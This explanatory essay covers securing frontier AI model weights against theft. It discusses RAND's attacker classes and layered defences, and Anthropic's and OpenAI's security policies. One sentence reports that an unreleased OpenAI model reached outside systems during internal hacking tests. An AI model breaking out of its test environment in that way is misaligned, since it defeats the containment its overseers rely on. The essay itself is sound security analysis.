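RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought they would severely harm that work and wouldn't stop a thief. Each group may be right about different machines. A research cluster has little reason to send much data out, so a low limit would barely disrupt its work and could stretch a theft over months. A public service needs a much higher limit to send out its answers, which would let a thief copy the weights faster.

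The experts agreed far more about confidential computing, in which the processor keeps the weights encrypted in memory and shields them from the rest of the machine while using them. The machine's administrators should then be unable to read them. This could help a great deal at inference hosts, because the developer wouldn't have to trust everyone there who can log in. In 2024, RAND thought the technique feasible in the near term but not ready for production.

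### Why stopping criminals is not enough to stop states

Much ordinary security works by making a company a worse target than other companies. A crime syndicate that finds an AI developer too hard to rob can rob a cryptocurrency exchange instead. But a state intelligence service that wants a particular closed model can get it only from the developer or the few organisations with a copy, so it has a reason to keep trying.

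RAND judged eight of its 38 attack methods likely infeasible for attackers up to OC3 but feasible for those at OC4 or OC5. A developer could block the other 30 completely and still be open to all eight. RAND warns that extra spending against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another, so excellent passwords won't stop someone who can walk into the data centre.

The cost of an attack is also a poor guide. RAND gives the example of an unknown flaw in the Chrome browser that costs $500,000 to buy or develop, which would be half of a crime syndicate's assumed budget. But a state service that already has it for other operations can reuse it for very little.

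RAND's higher levels have more layers, which reflects this difference. As an invented example, suppose each layer stops 90% of a criminal's attempts. Two independent layers would then let through 1%. If a state service, with its stock of unknown flaws, can beat each layer half the time, two layers would let through 25% of its attempts, four layers 6% and eight layers 0.4%. These results depend heavily on the layers being independent. If one administrator's account controls all eight, an attacker who takes over that account can get past them all.

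RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but their views on the top levels ranged from thinking that SL3 measures would stop every attacker to thinking that no system could seriously hinder the best state operations.

### What developers say they protect against

Anthropic is unusually specific about which attackers it doesn't expect to stop. It applies its ASL-3 protections to models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. In its February risk report, Anthropic said these protections should keep the weights safe from most non-state attackers, including criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It put "state-sponsored programs that specifically target us" out of scope, along with about ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state. It also excluded "sophisticated insiders, or insiders who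 have persistent access to systems that process model weights".

Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders as those who have persistent access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access, so even an unskilled engineer who can request access counts as sophisticated. ASL-3 therefore covers people in the position of Coinbase's support agents but leaves out the insiders with the best chance of taking weights. Anthropic does have controls on these insiders, such as approval by a second employee, but it doesn't claim that the controls would stop someone determined.

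Before 14 May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's record of changes. An amendment that day extended the exclusion to sophisticated insiders who don't work for a state. An engineer who steals weights to pay off debts was within the policy's scope under the old wording, at least on its face, but is now excluded.

Anthropic kept the exclusions in its August risk report. According to rud.is, the company wrote that no frontier developer currently meets the standard of stopping sophisticated insiders and states that chain together unknown flaws. It listed ten controls on its weights but redacted caveats on six of them, so outsiders can't tell which ones have known weaknesses. It also expects protecting weights to get harder, because new computing sites are coming online at providers whose security varies, and because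 stealing weights becomes more attractive as developers make distillation and anonymous access more difficult.

Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry go well beyond its own commitments. The thresholds at which its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) calls for SL4 include AI that can automate research or dramatically speed it up. The policy says that developers at that point should also be able to argue that even malicious employees with the highest level of access couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe. Restrictions on staff would apply to everyone up to the chief executive. But Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. Its own plans for that threshold consist of security research projects, comprehensive logs and other measures, and it doesn't promise to reach a particular SL level.

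OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 ties safeguards to what a model can do. A model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development as well. The second rule matters for theft because someone can steal a model long before its release. ailabwatch criticised this version in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. It wanted OpenAI to say which attackers it planned to withstand and which it did not, as Anthropic does. It also wanted evidence from security tests, such as a statement that competent testers had tried a particular attack and failed.

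OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal hacking tests. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was tightening network access and permissions across its research systems and had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). OpenAI also promised to give outside testers "recommended security controls" for higher-risk work. This is a sensible response to vendor risk, but because the controls are only recommended, the protection depends on testers adopting them.

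### Should vendor security or defence against states come first?

The reason to start with ordinary security is that developers still make basic mistakes. Contractors got a key that opened a restricted model, and a single setting left vendor traffic unfiltered for eleven months. Attackers without a state's resources can exploit errors like these, and state services will exploit them too. RAND generally advises developers to finish one security level before putting much effort into the next, partly because costs rise steeply with each level.

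Anthropic faced a similar choice in May 2026. It had planned two "moonshot" projects, one of them a research environment with extreme security. According to its roadmap, Anthropic postponed the first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that the same people could speed up a broad programme of security improvements, which it judged would do more for safety. That programme covers the company's own systems as well as vendors, so the example is an imperfect test of the question, but it shows that the two kinds of work compete for the same staff.

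Critics think this delays defence against the most serious attackers for too long. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the exclusion of states and thought it would be extremely bad if someone stole Model 2, an unreleased Anthropic model. A commenter on *The Checklist*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, argued that even SL4 would be too weak for AI that substantially accelerates research, because SL4 isn't meant to stop a state's top-priority operations. The commenter thought that if such AI was coming soon, having extreme security in place by the time it arrived was the most important thing to work on.

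Timing is the strongest part of their case. In the roadmap, Anthropic says its models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, but its target for the broad improvements is July 2027. RAND warned that some of the measures needed for SL5 may take years. A developer that secures its vendors before it starts redesigning its data centres could finish the redesign years late.

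Anthropic's results so far partly support both sides. In May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments and measured how much they slowed the work, and it planned to run models in isolated environments soon. It had also built a system that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights, which might help expose data hidden in a model's responses. But it had not focused on matching physical security for the prototypes, because it prioritized other work.

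Both RAND teams offer a partial solution, which is to start the slowest items early. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise organisations that may eventually need the top levels to plan now for buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks, even if the work won't be finished for years. Planning costs much less than building, so it needn't take much money from vendor security.

How to divide the rest depends on how much of the risk comes through vendors. In the earlier invented example, criminals who broke in through an ordinary vendor, together with a state that bought access from them, had about a 0.4% yearly chance of stealing the weights. Halving the number of footholds would reduce that chance by 0.2 percentage points. Suppose that states also attack the developer directly, and that spending the same money on defences against those attacks could halve their chance of success. If that chance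 is 0.1% a year, the spending removes only 0.05 points, and the money would do more good on vendor security. If it is 2%, the spending removes a full point, five times as much as better vendor security would. The two options are equal when the chance is about 0.4%, and a developer can't determine from public breach records whether its own chance is higher or lower than that.

The case for controls on the weights themselves depends less on the answer. A device that halved everyone's chance of copying the weights out would remove 0.25 points in the first case and 1.2 in the second, more than either alternative. It would not protect customer records, training data or access keys, so a developer that bought only the device would still have vendor breaches.
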